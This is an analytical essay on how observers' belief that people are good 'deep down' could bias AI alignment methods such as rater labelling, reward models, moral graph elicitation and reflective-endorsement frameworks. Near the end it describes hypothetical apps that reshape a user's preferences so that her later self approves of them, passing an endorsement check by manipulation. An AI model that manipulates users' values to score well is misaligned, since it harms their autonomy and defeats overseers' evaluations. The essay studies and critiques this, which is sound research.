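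Some of the evidence that people are unaware that morality influences them is weaker than it looks. In the study of liberals and conservatives, fewer than 6% of participants chose a norm as the way to find a person's true preference, but the only norms offered were what other people would choose and what they say one should choose. Neither describes a conviction about abortion very well. When Study 1 offered "because it is the right thing to do" as a reason, between 36% and 46% of participants chose it in the stealing, harmful-product and supplier cases. Many people will therefore acknowledge a moral reason if the case is clear and they are given the words for it. Morality can also influence people indirectly. A participant who thought "hardly anyone really wants to steal" would have had little reason to say that goodness reveals preferences.

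Still, a developer would probably not catch the problem by asking raters to justify their answers. The explanations would mostly be theories about instinct and deliberation, each plausible on its own. The inconsistency would show only when the developer compared a rater's explanations across mirror cases and found that she trusted deliberation in one and instinct in the other.

### One's own second thoughts

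There is some evidence that people trust their own deliberation more than other people's. Mata and Vaz, in *Self-other differences in the perceived authenticity of attitudes expressed toward social groups* (2024), asked 216 people for their attitudes to ten groups. People generally think it is acceptable to dislike five of these groups, such as terrorists, but frown on prejudice towards the other five, such as homeless people. Participants answered first as fast as they could, then again with as much time as they liked.

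Afterwards, participants saw both of their answers and rated how far each reflected a true attitude and predicted behaviour. For half of them, the researchers falsely presented these as the most common answers from earlier participants, so that the answers themselves wouldn't differ between the groups. Participants considered their slow answers more authentic than their fast ones when they knew the answers were theirs, but not when they thought the answers were other people's. Mata and Vaz also cite Garrison and colleagues, who found that people regard self-controlled actions as more authentic in themselves and impulsive actions as more authentic in others.

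If this holds for AI users and raters, Ruth may regard her Sunday decision as her real view while a rater treats it as no more real than what she tapped at 1 a.m. But a "most common answer" describes a group, and people might give more credit to one person's second thoughts if they could read that person's reasons.

*The Head, Heart, and Soul* also reports contrary evidence. Neither Study 1 nor Supplemental Study S1B found that people weighed gut and head differently for themselves than for others. One possible reason is that those studies asked people to imagine a conflict, while Mata and Vaz showed participants answers they had just given about groups such as gay people and people with AIDS. A participant whose first answer was harsher than her second had a strong motive to regard the second as the real one. If that explains the difference, users and raters should disagree most about questions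 where a user's first reaction would embarrass her, and hardly at all about neutral questions, such as whether she prefers cats or dogs.

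## How would the belief distort judgements of what someone would endorse?

A participant who misjudges a stranger in an experiment does the stranger no harm. If an AI developer builds a system on the same kind of judgement, the system may act on the mistake. The good-true-self belief could get in at four points:

- A designer may define "what the user would endorse" in a way that favours the conclusions he thinks people ought to reach.
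- A rater who has to say what a user would want on reflection may answer with what she herself approves of.
- A user who reports on her own values may describe the person she believes she is deep down, even where she has decided otherwise.
- A language model that predicts someone's considered view may have picked up the habit from human writing or from raters' labels.

A designer's bias is hard to spot when it takes the form of a technical choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), for example, defines reflective endorsement by whether a person, judging by her preferences at a later time $T$, would still support a course of events or wish it revised. Ruth makes that judgement, but somebody has to choose $T$. She may regret the late night at breakfast, yet be glad in twenty years, when her children have left home, that she had an hour to herself. A designer who is sure that Ruth really wants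 to sleep will think breakfast is the natural time to ask.

### A rater who sometimes answers for herself

A simple model shows how biased raters could affect a set of labels. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose raters must choose between A, "on reflection, Ruth would want to stop watching", and B, "on reflection, Ruth would want to keep the hour". With probability $w$, a rater picks the option she herself approves of. Otherwise she correctly reports what Ruth endorses. The share of raters who approve of A, $q$, is 80%.

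If Ruth endorses B, a rater misjudges her only if the rater substitutes their own opinion for hers and approves of A, which has probability $wq$. If Ruth endorses A, the probability of a mistake is $w(1-q)$.

| Chance of a wrong label | $w = 0.3$ | $w = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| User endorses B, one rater | 24% | 56% |
| User endorses A, one rater | 6% | 14% |
| User endorses B, majority of 101 raters | almost zero | about 89% |
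| User endorses A, majority of 101 raters | almost zero | almost zero |

At either value of $w$, a single rater is four times as likely to misread a user who disagrees with most raters as one who agrees with them. Developers usually deal with unreliable raters by hiring more and taking a majority vote. That works very well at $w = 0.3$, but at $w = 0.7$ it makes errors more common for users who endorse B. A majority vote among three raters mislabels these users 59% of the time, a vote among eleven 66%, and a vote among 101 about 89%.

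The reason is that as the number of independent raters grows, the share of them who choose A settles closer and closer to $wq$. If $wq$ is below one half, A almost certainly loses the vote. If it is above one half, A almost certainly wins. So more raters make the error more certain whenever

$$wq > \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad w > \frac{1}{2q}.$$

With $q = 0.8$, the threshold is $w = 0.625$. If 95% of raters approve of A, it falls to about 0.53, and if raters are evenly divided, no value of $w$ is high enough. The majority vote is therefore least safe on the questions where raters agree most about what is good. (This is the unwelcome side of Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a large group of judges who are each right more often than not will almost always be right together.)

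Some developers have relied on combining raters' judgements to make them more accurate. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers who hoped in 2022 that data diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve them about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. That hope may have been reasonable for the judgements they were collecting, which were about how helpful and harmless responses were. Whether it is reasonable for judgements about another person's considered values depends on which side of the threshold the raters fall.

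Averaging behaves differently from voting. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, studied people who estimate what share of a group would find a comment toxic. They split the expected squared error of an average of $k$ estimates into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

Here $\mu$ is the bias that the estimators share, $V$ is how much their estimates scatter around that bias, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between their remaining errors. Only the last term shrinks as $k$ grows. In their data, human estimates improved quickly with the first few people and then levelled off. A developer who averaged the labels in the model above would have the same problem. At $w = 0.3$, 24% of the labels for a user who endorses B would be wrong however many labels the developer bought, although a vote would hide this.

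The model overstates raters' accuracy in one respect, because it assumes that a rater who sets her own opinion aside knows what the user endorses. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) had three people judge each of 300 cases on another person's behalf, and found that they often struggled to identify that person's preferences. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), social media users labelled the emotions in their own posts, and labels from both human raters and language models showed only poor to fair agreement with theirs. Human raters did better when they were demographically similar to the post's author.

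Raters aren't always consistent about their own views either. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions. A majority vote would mostly remove random errors, but adding raters wouldn't necessarily remove these.

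### What a reward model learns from these labels

Developers often use labels to train a reward model, a program that scores an AI's possible responses, and then train the AI to produce responses that score well. The usual kind, called a Bradley–Terry model, assumes that raters prefer A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If a share $s$ of the labels favours A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$.

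Suppose first that each user has stated her considered view in the prompt, so the reward model can take it into account. For users who endorse B, the gap is $-1.15$ at $w = 0.3$, which correctly favours B. At $w = 0.7$ it is $+0.24$, so the reward model slightly favours A even though these users have said they endorse B. If the developer replaces the individual labels with 101-rater majority verdicts before training, the gap grows to about $+2.1$, because taking majorities turns a near tie among raters into a strong preference.

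*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that majority voting on raters' labels before training is standard. It also found that keeping every rater's label may not preserve the disagreement, because reward models trained that way still gave contested pairs of responses score gaps similar to those for pairs that raters agreed on. A reward model's scores may therefore not show when raters were as divided as 56–44.

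Often the prompt doesn't include the user's considered view. The reward model then has to fit one gap to everybody. If a share $u$ of users endorse A, the share of labels that favour A is

$$s = wq + (1-w)u.$$

If 40% of users endorse A and 60% endorse B, 52% of the pooled labels favour A even at $w = 0.3$, where a majority vote would get almost every individual right. The reward model therefore learns to score A above B, even though most users endorse B.

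*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's label but that the reward model can't see, such as the rater's own approval. The paper proves that a reward model trained on such data combines the hidden views using a voting rule called the Borda count, in which a response scores well if it tends to win comparisons with other responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this rule favours a compromise that no group of raters strongly objects to over a response with narrower majority support.

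The groups in question are groups of raters, so this is less fair than it sounds. An assistant trained this way might tell Ruth that the evening is hers to spend, then gently suggest bed. Raters with most viewpoints could accept that reply. But if she has already decided to keep the hour, the assistant is still nagging her, and the reward model's score doesn't separate users' values from raters' opinions.

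### Why the experiments don't give a value for w

Everything here depends on $w$, but the published ratings from the experiments on Jim and the others are not enough to work it out.

A rating measures how strongly someone agrees, while $w$ is the probability that she swaps one answer for another. The racist Jim's pull toward equality got an average rating of 4.41 on a nine-point scale, which could have come from a group who all felt unsure or from two groups who were certain and opposed. Converting a rating into a probability can easily mislead. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) had 24 language models rate their own altruism from 1 to 7, rescaled the average of 5.65 to 77.5%, and compared it with the 65.6% of forced choices in which they picked the altruistic option. He concluded that models overestimate their altruism. But a rating of 5.65 doesn't predict that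 a model will pick the altruistic option 77.5% of the time, so the size of that gap means little.

The experiments also asked what a character valued, or whether an act reflected his true self, rather than what he would endorse after more thought. $w$ measures how far a judgement departs from a fact, but the characters had no later views to compare judgements with. Even in the abortion interviews, which most closely resembled rating work, participants read their own views only into speakers who were torn, so there was no correct answer to measure the error against.

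Other research suggests that $w$ is above zero even among people who are trying hard. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed that decisions for a dying partner should follow the partner's wishes, but they couldn't entirely put their own wishes aside. According to the study, a wrong decision may also come from a difference in how much risk the two partners accept, rather than from misjudging the dying partner's wishes. Raters have less at stake than a spouse and know much less about the person.

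### A mirror-case test

A developer could measure the bias directly by writing pairs of stories that match in how much a person reflects and how firm their conclusion is, but have opposite moral content. After each story, she would ask, "Would this person endorse it on reflection?"

A developer could start with the two stories about Jim in Newman and colleagues' experiment. They describe what Jim believes and what he wishes he didn't feel, but not that he has thought it over. She would have to add the same evidence of reflection to both, such as several months of reading and long talks with people who disagree with him. She would also have to replace the question about what Jim values.

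Using topics on which raters disagree would help test for this bias. In one story, Dan grew up in a secular family and feels drawn to prayer. After months of thought, he concludes that he should stop praying, and he wishes the pull would go away. In the mirror story, Dan grew up in a devout family, feels drawn to give up prayer, concludes that he should continue, and wishes that pull would go away. Raters judge whether Dan would, on reflection, endorse acting on the pull. Both stories support the answer "no". If religious raters say "yes" more often for the first Dan and secular raters do so for the second, they are reading their own values into him. A general feeling that prayer is the deeper urge can't explain the whole pattern, because the two groups should err in opposite directions.

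In the rater model, the test also measures $w$. A rater who approves of the pull wrongly says "yes" with probability $w$, and one who disapproves never does. If raters also make random mistakes at the same rate in both stories, the developer can cancel these out by subtracting the disapproving raters' share of "yes" answers from the approving raters' share. So if 35% of approving raters and 5% of disapproving raters said "yes", $w$ would be about 0.3. The developer should repeat the test with stories in which the person endorses the pull, because a rater might project a "yes" more readily than a "no".

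Even carefully written stories can't show whether raters are mistaken when they answer two stories differently. If Kauppinen is right that charitable observers are usually correct, racist conclusions may be less likely than egalitarian ones to survive further thought, and the raters' different answers could be accurate. To check, the developer would need to study real people. She could interview them in the middle of a decision, ask them again a month later, and have raters predict the later answer from the first interview. This would cost far more, and the cases wouldn't come in matched pairs, but it would show whether raters are mistaken as well as whether they treat the two kinds of conclusion differently.

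A language model can take the same test with some precautions. The tester should ask for the model's own moral opinion in a separate conversation, so that this opinion doesn't influence the prediction. She should write new stories, since a model may have read the published ones and the articles about them. She also can't treat repeated runs as if they were different people. When *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) repeated a moral psychology survey on GPT-3.5, 516 of 520 runs gave one story the same rating for praise, and every run gave its counterpart the maximum blame, which ruined the planned analysis. The tester would therefore learn more from two hundred different story pairs than from repeating one pair two hundred times.

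### Language models as judges of motives

Searches have found no study that tested a language model on the two Jims or any similar pair, so it is still unknown whether models show the good-true-self belief or the valuing asymmetry. The available evidence is on related questions.

The closest test concerns the Knobe effect, the tendency to judge harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. In the original experiment, a company chairman starts a programme without caring about its side effect on the environment. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reports that 82% of people said he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally when the side effect was good. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave 80 such scenarios to three small open models. They tested a pretrained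 version of each model, which had learned only to continue text, and a finetuned version, which had further training to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The table shows how much more intentional the models rated the harmful side effects than the helpful ones, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Pretrained | Finetuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
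| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |

In an earlier study with 22 people, the gap was 3.15. In a larger Gemma model, it was 0.39 before finetuning and 6.07 after. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that finetuning introduces the bias. If so, training on human preferences would be a likely way for models to pick up the good-true-self belief too. But pretrained models often can't answer questions properly, and one that gave middling numbers regardless of the story would also show no gap. The pretrained averages, between 3.5 and 5.6, seem to fit that explanation.

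Raimondi and colleagues also replaced the finetuned model's internal activity at a single layer with the pretrained model's, which almost eliminated the gap with little loss on general benchmarks. This repair is promising, but closing the gap doesn't show that the repaired models still judged intentions sensibly. The Knobe effect ties people more closely to the harm they do, whereas the belief in good true selves separates them from it, so a model could easily have one without the other.

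Models seem inclined to think well of people who do the right thing. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of people about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it. Both models and people generally thought better of the doctor's character if he reported it. In the main comparison, however, people rated his wish to help others about the same whether he spoke up or stayed silent (a change of $-0.01$ on a six-point scale), while all five models rated it higher when he spoke up, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also suspected more hostility in the doctor when he spoke up, but the models mostly didn't.

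A rater with that habit would judge mixed motives poorly. But silence and disclosure are different acts that give different evidence about a person, so comparing them isn't a mirror-case test. Most of the five models, which include GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, are also well behind current ones.

Moral opinion can affect judgements unrelated to morality. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 68 sentences in which the goodness of the act and the number of grammatical errors varied independently. People judged the two separately, but most open-weight models, whose internal parameters are public, did not. On a scale from $-10$ to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of $-3.77$ to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a similar sentence about paying for clean water. Closed models passed the grammar test, but several models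 of both kinds, including GPT-5.4 nano, valued a watch or a clock lower if it appeared beside a wrongful act. When Cho and colleagues suppressed the internal direction that represented moral value, ratings of grammar and price became more accurate. If moral content can distort a model's grammar ratings, there is reason to check whether the model's moral opinion also distorts its judgement of what Ruth would endorse.

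Models may also overestimate how many people share their views. Choi, Hong and Kim found this false consensus effect in popular models of the time (*People will agree what I think*, 2024). The effect could produce the same labels as a belief that true selves are good, so a mirror-case test would have to separate the two, perhaps by also asking the model how many people hold each opinion.

Some evidence favours models. Amin and colleagues found that one model estimate of a group's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct ratings from its members, and less biased than human guesses about the group. But they also found that switching on a model's reasoning could make its estimates worse. They attribute this to the model drifting from estimating what people think to applying a standard of what counts as toxic. With the same drift in a judgement about endorsement, the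 model would estimate what Ruth ought to approve of instead of what she would approve of.

### Predicting what people think after deliberation

Extrapolating someone's values requires more than knowing their present attitudes. The best available check on such extrapolations comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that these polls aim to reveal what a representative group of the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it more deeply. Organisers survey the group before and after it deliberates, so researchers can compare a model's predictions with the actual results.

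In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used America in One Room, a 2019 event with 526 American voters. They gave language models the voters' demographic profiles and had the models answer the survey before and after reading balanced briefing material. On five questions about the opposing party, the voters became less hostile by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Change in hostility |
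|---|---|
| Voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

Three models predicted that reflection would make people far more generous than it did, as one would expect from an observer who believes everyone is good deep down. GPT-5.1 predicted the opposite, so the models share no bias toward the good. A control experiment makes even the generous predictions hard to interpret. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini both predicted a fall of 0.75 points. Much of the apparent change in views may therefore have come from putting any long text before the question. The voters had also talked to one another in moderated groups, while the models only read.

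*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning switched off. It compared them with a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Each model simulated 498 citizens based on real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. Among the real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. Initial support among the simulated citizens ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After they read summaries of the arguments and held a discussion, a majority opposed finishing the reactors in all six models.

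When Jang and colleagues asked directly, every model correctly answered that the real panel had recommended finishing construction, so the models didn't lack information about the result. The discussion didn't cause most of the shift either, because simulated citizens who never saw one another's arguments ended up with similar views. Perhaps the models lean the same way on nuclear power and simulate anyone who thinks for long enough as coming to that view. The study can't establish this, and its simulated discussion was much less extensive than the real one, which included expert presentations and questions.

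Both studies compare groups, and searches found no study that tested predictions of one person's considered view. Jang and colleagues give a reason to expect predicting individuals to be harder. In a separate survey on environmental policy, two Koreans of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two of GPT-6-sol's simulated Koreans. More information about the person might help. But in the reactor study, telling the simulated citizens how their real counterparts had first answered improved the final totals mostly because the simulated citizens stuck to the side they were given, which is a good forecast only for people who won't change their minds.

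## Which AI methods depend on such judgements?

An AI developer can sometimes avoid predicting a person's considered view by helping her reflect and then asking her. Other methods ask strangers which changes in someone's values are improvements, or leave the prediction to a language model. The belief that the true self is good can do the most harm when the observer knows little about the person and she cannot correct him.

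### Interviewing people about their values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed moral graph elicitation, a way of collecting the values that an AI should follow when it answers a difficult question. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use in making choices, except those that are merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend cares whether the place is open and whether the two of them can talk there, but only the second criterion reflects a value.

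In their trial, 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation, each chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Another was from a parent whose ten-year-old spent all his time at his computer and refused to do his homework. The third was about what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If someone offered a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect, or for a time when the participant had lived by it. It used the answers to write a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to. Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with a card.

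This is much safer than asking raters, because people describe their own values and can reject the chatbot's description. But the chatbot still interprets what they tell it, and its designers expected it to find something agreeable behind the slogans. That expectation resembles the good-true-self belief, since both assume that what is divisive in a person is superficial and that something better lies underneath. The Meaning Alignment Institute, which ran the trial, wrote in an earlier report on it, *OpenAI x DFT*, that the chatbot usually found "a relatable, more universal value that many would agree with".

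Klingefjord and colleagues published one interview in full. The participant began by saying that abortion was murder, that life is sacred to God, and that the baby feels pain and has a soul. Later she mentioned that she had matured in her faith and stopped being pro-choice. The chatbot replied that part of what she valued seemed to be "the process of maturation and reflection", although she had only described changing her mind about abortion and had not said she valued the process. The interview produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which covers her religious beliefs, her feelings of loyalty and blessing, and the consequences of not following her religion, but does not mention the baby.

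The participant said that the card was exactly right, as long as the user was a Christian, because she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot answered that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, and asked her to think only about ChatGPT's conversations with her. She agreed, again "only with fellow Christians". Yet the Meaning Alignment Institute hoped to build one model that would work for people of all parties and cultures. So her approval rested partly on a misleading account of the card's purpose.

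One interview can't show how common such problems were, and 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well. Still, a person can correct a card only if she notices what is missing from it and knows how developers will use it.

### Did the person in the story become wiser?

The second stage of the method relies on other people's judgements. GPT-4 picks two cards that might be a less wise and a wiser version of the same concern. It works out what both values are really about and what the second one clarifies, then writes a first-person story about someone who moved from the first to the second. Participants read three such stories, chosen to be close to their own concerns, and say whether the person became wiser.

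In one example, the narrator used to believe in discipline. He stuck to routines and followed role models, but often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a conversation about astronomy with a friend led him to read for hours, and he realised that he could achieve things more enjoyably through curiosity than he had through discipline.

If most voters think that the person became wiser, and few disagree, Klingefjord and colleagues add a link from the old value to the new one. The values and links form the moral graph, which had 85 values and 100 links in the trial. They then rank the values with PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. If some voters think A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, the votes for A also raise D's score. A developer could train a model to follow the top value in each context.

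Newman and colleagues' first study also used short stories about people who had changed, and its participants tended to connect improvement with the true self. The question put to voters openly asks for an evaluation, and they can hardly answer it except by their own standards. That is fine if the developer wants to know what the public considers wise, but not if she treats the answer as what believers in discipline would endorse after more thought.

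Klingefjord and colleagues had the second meaning in mind. They define a person as considering one value wiser than another if, once she has learned to choose by it, she no longer needs the other. This might be because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with other things that matter. So whether curiosity is wiser than discipline for a strict father depends on how he would see it. But the voters may not be strict fathers, and they read about a fictional man who has already changed his mind.

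### Can "wiser" be told apart from "closer to my values"?

A story could easily go the other way. Suppose the narrator used to value curiosity above all else, and took up six instruments without learning any of them. Then a teacher made him practise scales every morning, and he discovered that he had wanted to play well all along. If voters thought that he too had become wiser, the votes would mostly measure how persuasive the stories were. If they approved only of the move to curiosity, they might be recognising wisdom or favouring a value they already held. The published results don't compare votes on matched stories of this kind. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people.

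The researchers report several results that might seem to show that voters were tracking wisdom. The most striking is how much voters agreed, though people who share an idea of the good, or who have all read the same one-sided story, will also agree. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, 71 possible links had enough votes to consider, and the researchers dropped only two because voters disagreed about which value was wiser. Republicans and Democrats often agreed, even about how to answer the girl considering an abortion.

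The researchers also showed participants their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% said their value had ended up in a fair position. This was the closest the study came to surveying people whose values had lost. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the result as 89% of people with a "less wise" value endorsing the winning value ahead of their own. That overstates the result, because people can think their value's position is fair without preferring the value that won, and because the main text gives the 89% as a share of participants generally, including those whose values did well.

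Klingefjord and colleagues take a third result as a sign that their method can find expert values without deciding in advance who the experts are. In 60 interviews, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people voted, though it slipped slightly when only direct votes were counted. But it came up in only about 13 of the 60 interviews (22%), and the others produced 19 different values. The woman who called abortion murder had once thought she was pregnant and said she would have had an abortion, so she may well be one of the 60. Her value lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises the user's own conscience. Experience doesn't seem to settle which value is wiser, and "Informed Autonomy" may have risen because many voters already believed in it.

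Participants also picked which values would be wise to apply to the question they had chosen. They picked cards written for that question 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other two questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this to show that the values generalise to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are so agreeable that people approve of them for almost any question.

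So the trial can't show whether voters judged a value wiser or just closer to their own, though a better trial could. The researchers already know each voter's own value, so they could check whether votes for a link come mainly from people who already hold something like the new value. It would be even better to give the most weight to votes from people who hold the old value. If believers in discipline read the case for curiosity, adopted it, and still preferred it a month later, that would be good evidence that they endorse the change, and stronger evidence than approval from people who never cared much about discipline.

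### Which wants count as values?

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend this work to the companies, markets and governments that surround AI systems. They want developers to use "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value without declaring which values are right. One way is to require that a new value improve on an old one from the perspective of the person who holds it, for example by correcting an error or filling a gap. If Ruth gives up her hour of videos, the change counts as an improvement only if she can see it as one.

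Edelman and colleagues have another aim that is harder to reconcile with leaving the decision to Ruth. They want models to distinguish "things most people would recognize as legitimate values", such as love, responsibility and community, from things like fads and addictions. Most people then become the observers who judge which values are legitimate. The researchers repeatedly use compulsive scrolling as an example of technology that erodes users' deeper goals, and they are surely right about many users. But a system built with that example in mind might classify Ruth's hour as an addiction without asking her, and then treat her considered decision to keep it as a symptom of that addiction.

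Edelman and colleagues warn that an assistant that tries to infer a user's "true" values without principled limits may project arbitrary interpretations onto her behaviour. Part of their answer is for the assistant to ask a user who mentions healthy living which aspects of health she cares about. In their illustration, she cares about vitality and joy rather than improving her biomarkers. This is plausible, but it is also the more attractive answer, and some people do want to lower their cholesterol. Designers should test such an assistant with users who give the less attractive answer and check that it accepts their answer.

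Edelman and colleagues also suggest that AI representatives could use moral graphs to negotiate for citizens when events move too fast for a poll. The representatives would extrapolate from values people had expressed earlier, and would have to give justifications that others could audit. Citizens could object to a mistaken extrapolation, but only after the representative had acted on it. One open question Edelman and colleagues list is how anyone could reliably tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation.

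### Teaching a model one person's standard

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid pooling people's judgements at all. Their system builds a separate reward model for each user, in four steps:

1. The user sees a varied handful of examples of an AI agent's behaviour and explains what is right or wrong with each.
2. A language model guesses which features of the behaviour matter to her and suggests others she might consider. She replies to both, and can start again if this changes her mind.
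3. The system shows her an example it is unsure about, and she explains her view of that one too.
4. A language model reads the whole conversation and judges new behaviour by her standard.

In the first study, 21 participants watched an agent collect apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each belonging to a different agent, and decided whether it was behaving respectfully. One participant considered only whether the agents stayed in their own orchards, while three others each used seven criteria. In the second study, nine participants decided what a driverless car should do when every option might harm someone.

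After the conversation, each participant labelled 50 cases, and Blair and colleagues compared the system's verdicts with 20 of those labels. They also tested a similar system without the reflective conversation, and small neural networks trained on up to 30 labels per person.

| Method | Respectful behaviour | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
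| Language model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

(The first column averages accuracy on respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing would score about 50%.)

The reflective conversation improved accuracy by 9 points in the first study (95% interval 5 to 13) and 12 in the second (4 to 27). It needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. The neural networks did much better on the driverless car, where participants agreed more with one another and a network could learn from everyone's labels at once. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, so the comparisons matter more than the absolute scores.

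They conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences. But part of the gain may come from the conversation changing participants' views, since they labelled the cases afterwards. In interviews, several said that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. Suppose the system suggested that picking up litter was respectful, and a participant agreed and labelled cases accordingly. A model that had read the conversation would predict her labels better than one that hadn't, even if the conversation had given her that view rather than uncovered it.

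Adopting a good suggestion is a normal part of reflection, and it doesn't make the resulting view any less Ruth's. But the language model determines which suggestions she sees. If she were defining a good evening, its questions might cover whether she would be tired the next day but never whether she had had any time to herself. A developer could test how much this matters by giving users different suggestions at random and checking how closely their definitions follow them.

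The belief could also affect the final step. Four examples leave a lot for the model to infer, and it was wrong about a third of the time. Its mistakes might be random, or they might lean towards its default standard of respect. A developer could check by having the model judge the same cases without the conversation. If its mistakes about a user usually matched those verdicts, it would be filling the gaps with its default standard. The user can correct any such mistakes she sees, but she will see few of the reward model's individual verdicts once a developer uses it to train an agent.

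### Letting a later self decide

A designer could also wait and let the user judge how things turned out. In *Constructive Alignment*, which describes a mathematical framework and reports no experiments, the judge is the person as she is at the end of some period. Let $\tau$ be the whole course of events, including the AI's actions and how the user's beliefs and preferences changed along the way. Let $\theta_T$ be her preferences at the final time $T$. The condition is

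$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures her dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by those final preferences. The tolerance limit $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction that the designer will accept.

The difficulty is that $\theta_T$ is itself one of the things the AI can change. Suppose Ruth rates her dissatisfaction from 0 to 10, and the limit is 3. Three versions of her video app might produce these results after six months:

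- The first app leaves her preferences alone. She stays up late most nights, rates her dissatisfaction at 5, and the app fails the test.
- The second shows her the same clips, mixed with cheerful videos by people who sleep four hours a night, until she no longer minds being tired. She gives it a 1.
- The third shows her frightening videos about lost sleep until she feels ashamed of wanting an hour to herself. Then it locks her out at eleven, and she is grateful. She also gives it a 1.

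The second and third apps pass because they changed the person who judges them. An observer who thinks Ruth really wants to sleep will probably call the second app manipulative and say that the third helped her become herself, even though both used the same method.

*Constructive Alignment* addresses this with a separate limit on influence. It compares the preferences a person would be expected to have under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those she would have under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as minimal intervention:

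$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $d$ measures distance. The gap $\Delta_\theta(t)$ must stay below a maximum at every step, and its sum over the whole period must stay within an "influence budget". The distance doesn't depend on whether a change is morally good or bad, so if the second and third apps moved Ruth equally far from the baseline, they would use the same amount of the budget. A protection against the good-true-self belief should have this property.

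The formula's limit at each step is supposed to control how quickly preferences change, but $\Delta_\theta(t)$ measures how far they have moved from the baseline by time $t$. An app could move Ruth's preferences to the limit on the first night and still comply. To control speed, the designer would have to limit how much $\Delta_\theta(t)$ grows from one step to the next.

A designer also has to choose the baseline and the size of the budget, and the belief could still influence those choices. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that a human tutor might be the right baseline in education. It considers a baseline of no intervention inadequate where people's existing preferences involve harms such as discrimination, addiction or violence, because intervention may then be needed to preserve their agency. This is sensible for heroin. But if a designer decides that Ruth's hour is an addiction, the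 third app is exempt from the limit while the second isn't. Designers will find such exemptions easiest to justify when the change brings users closer to the designers' own values.

Another rule forbids the AI from making people's factual beliefs less accurate. It would stop either app from lying to Ruth, but both could still influence her by choosing which true videos to show her.

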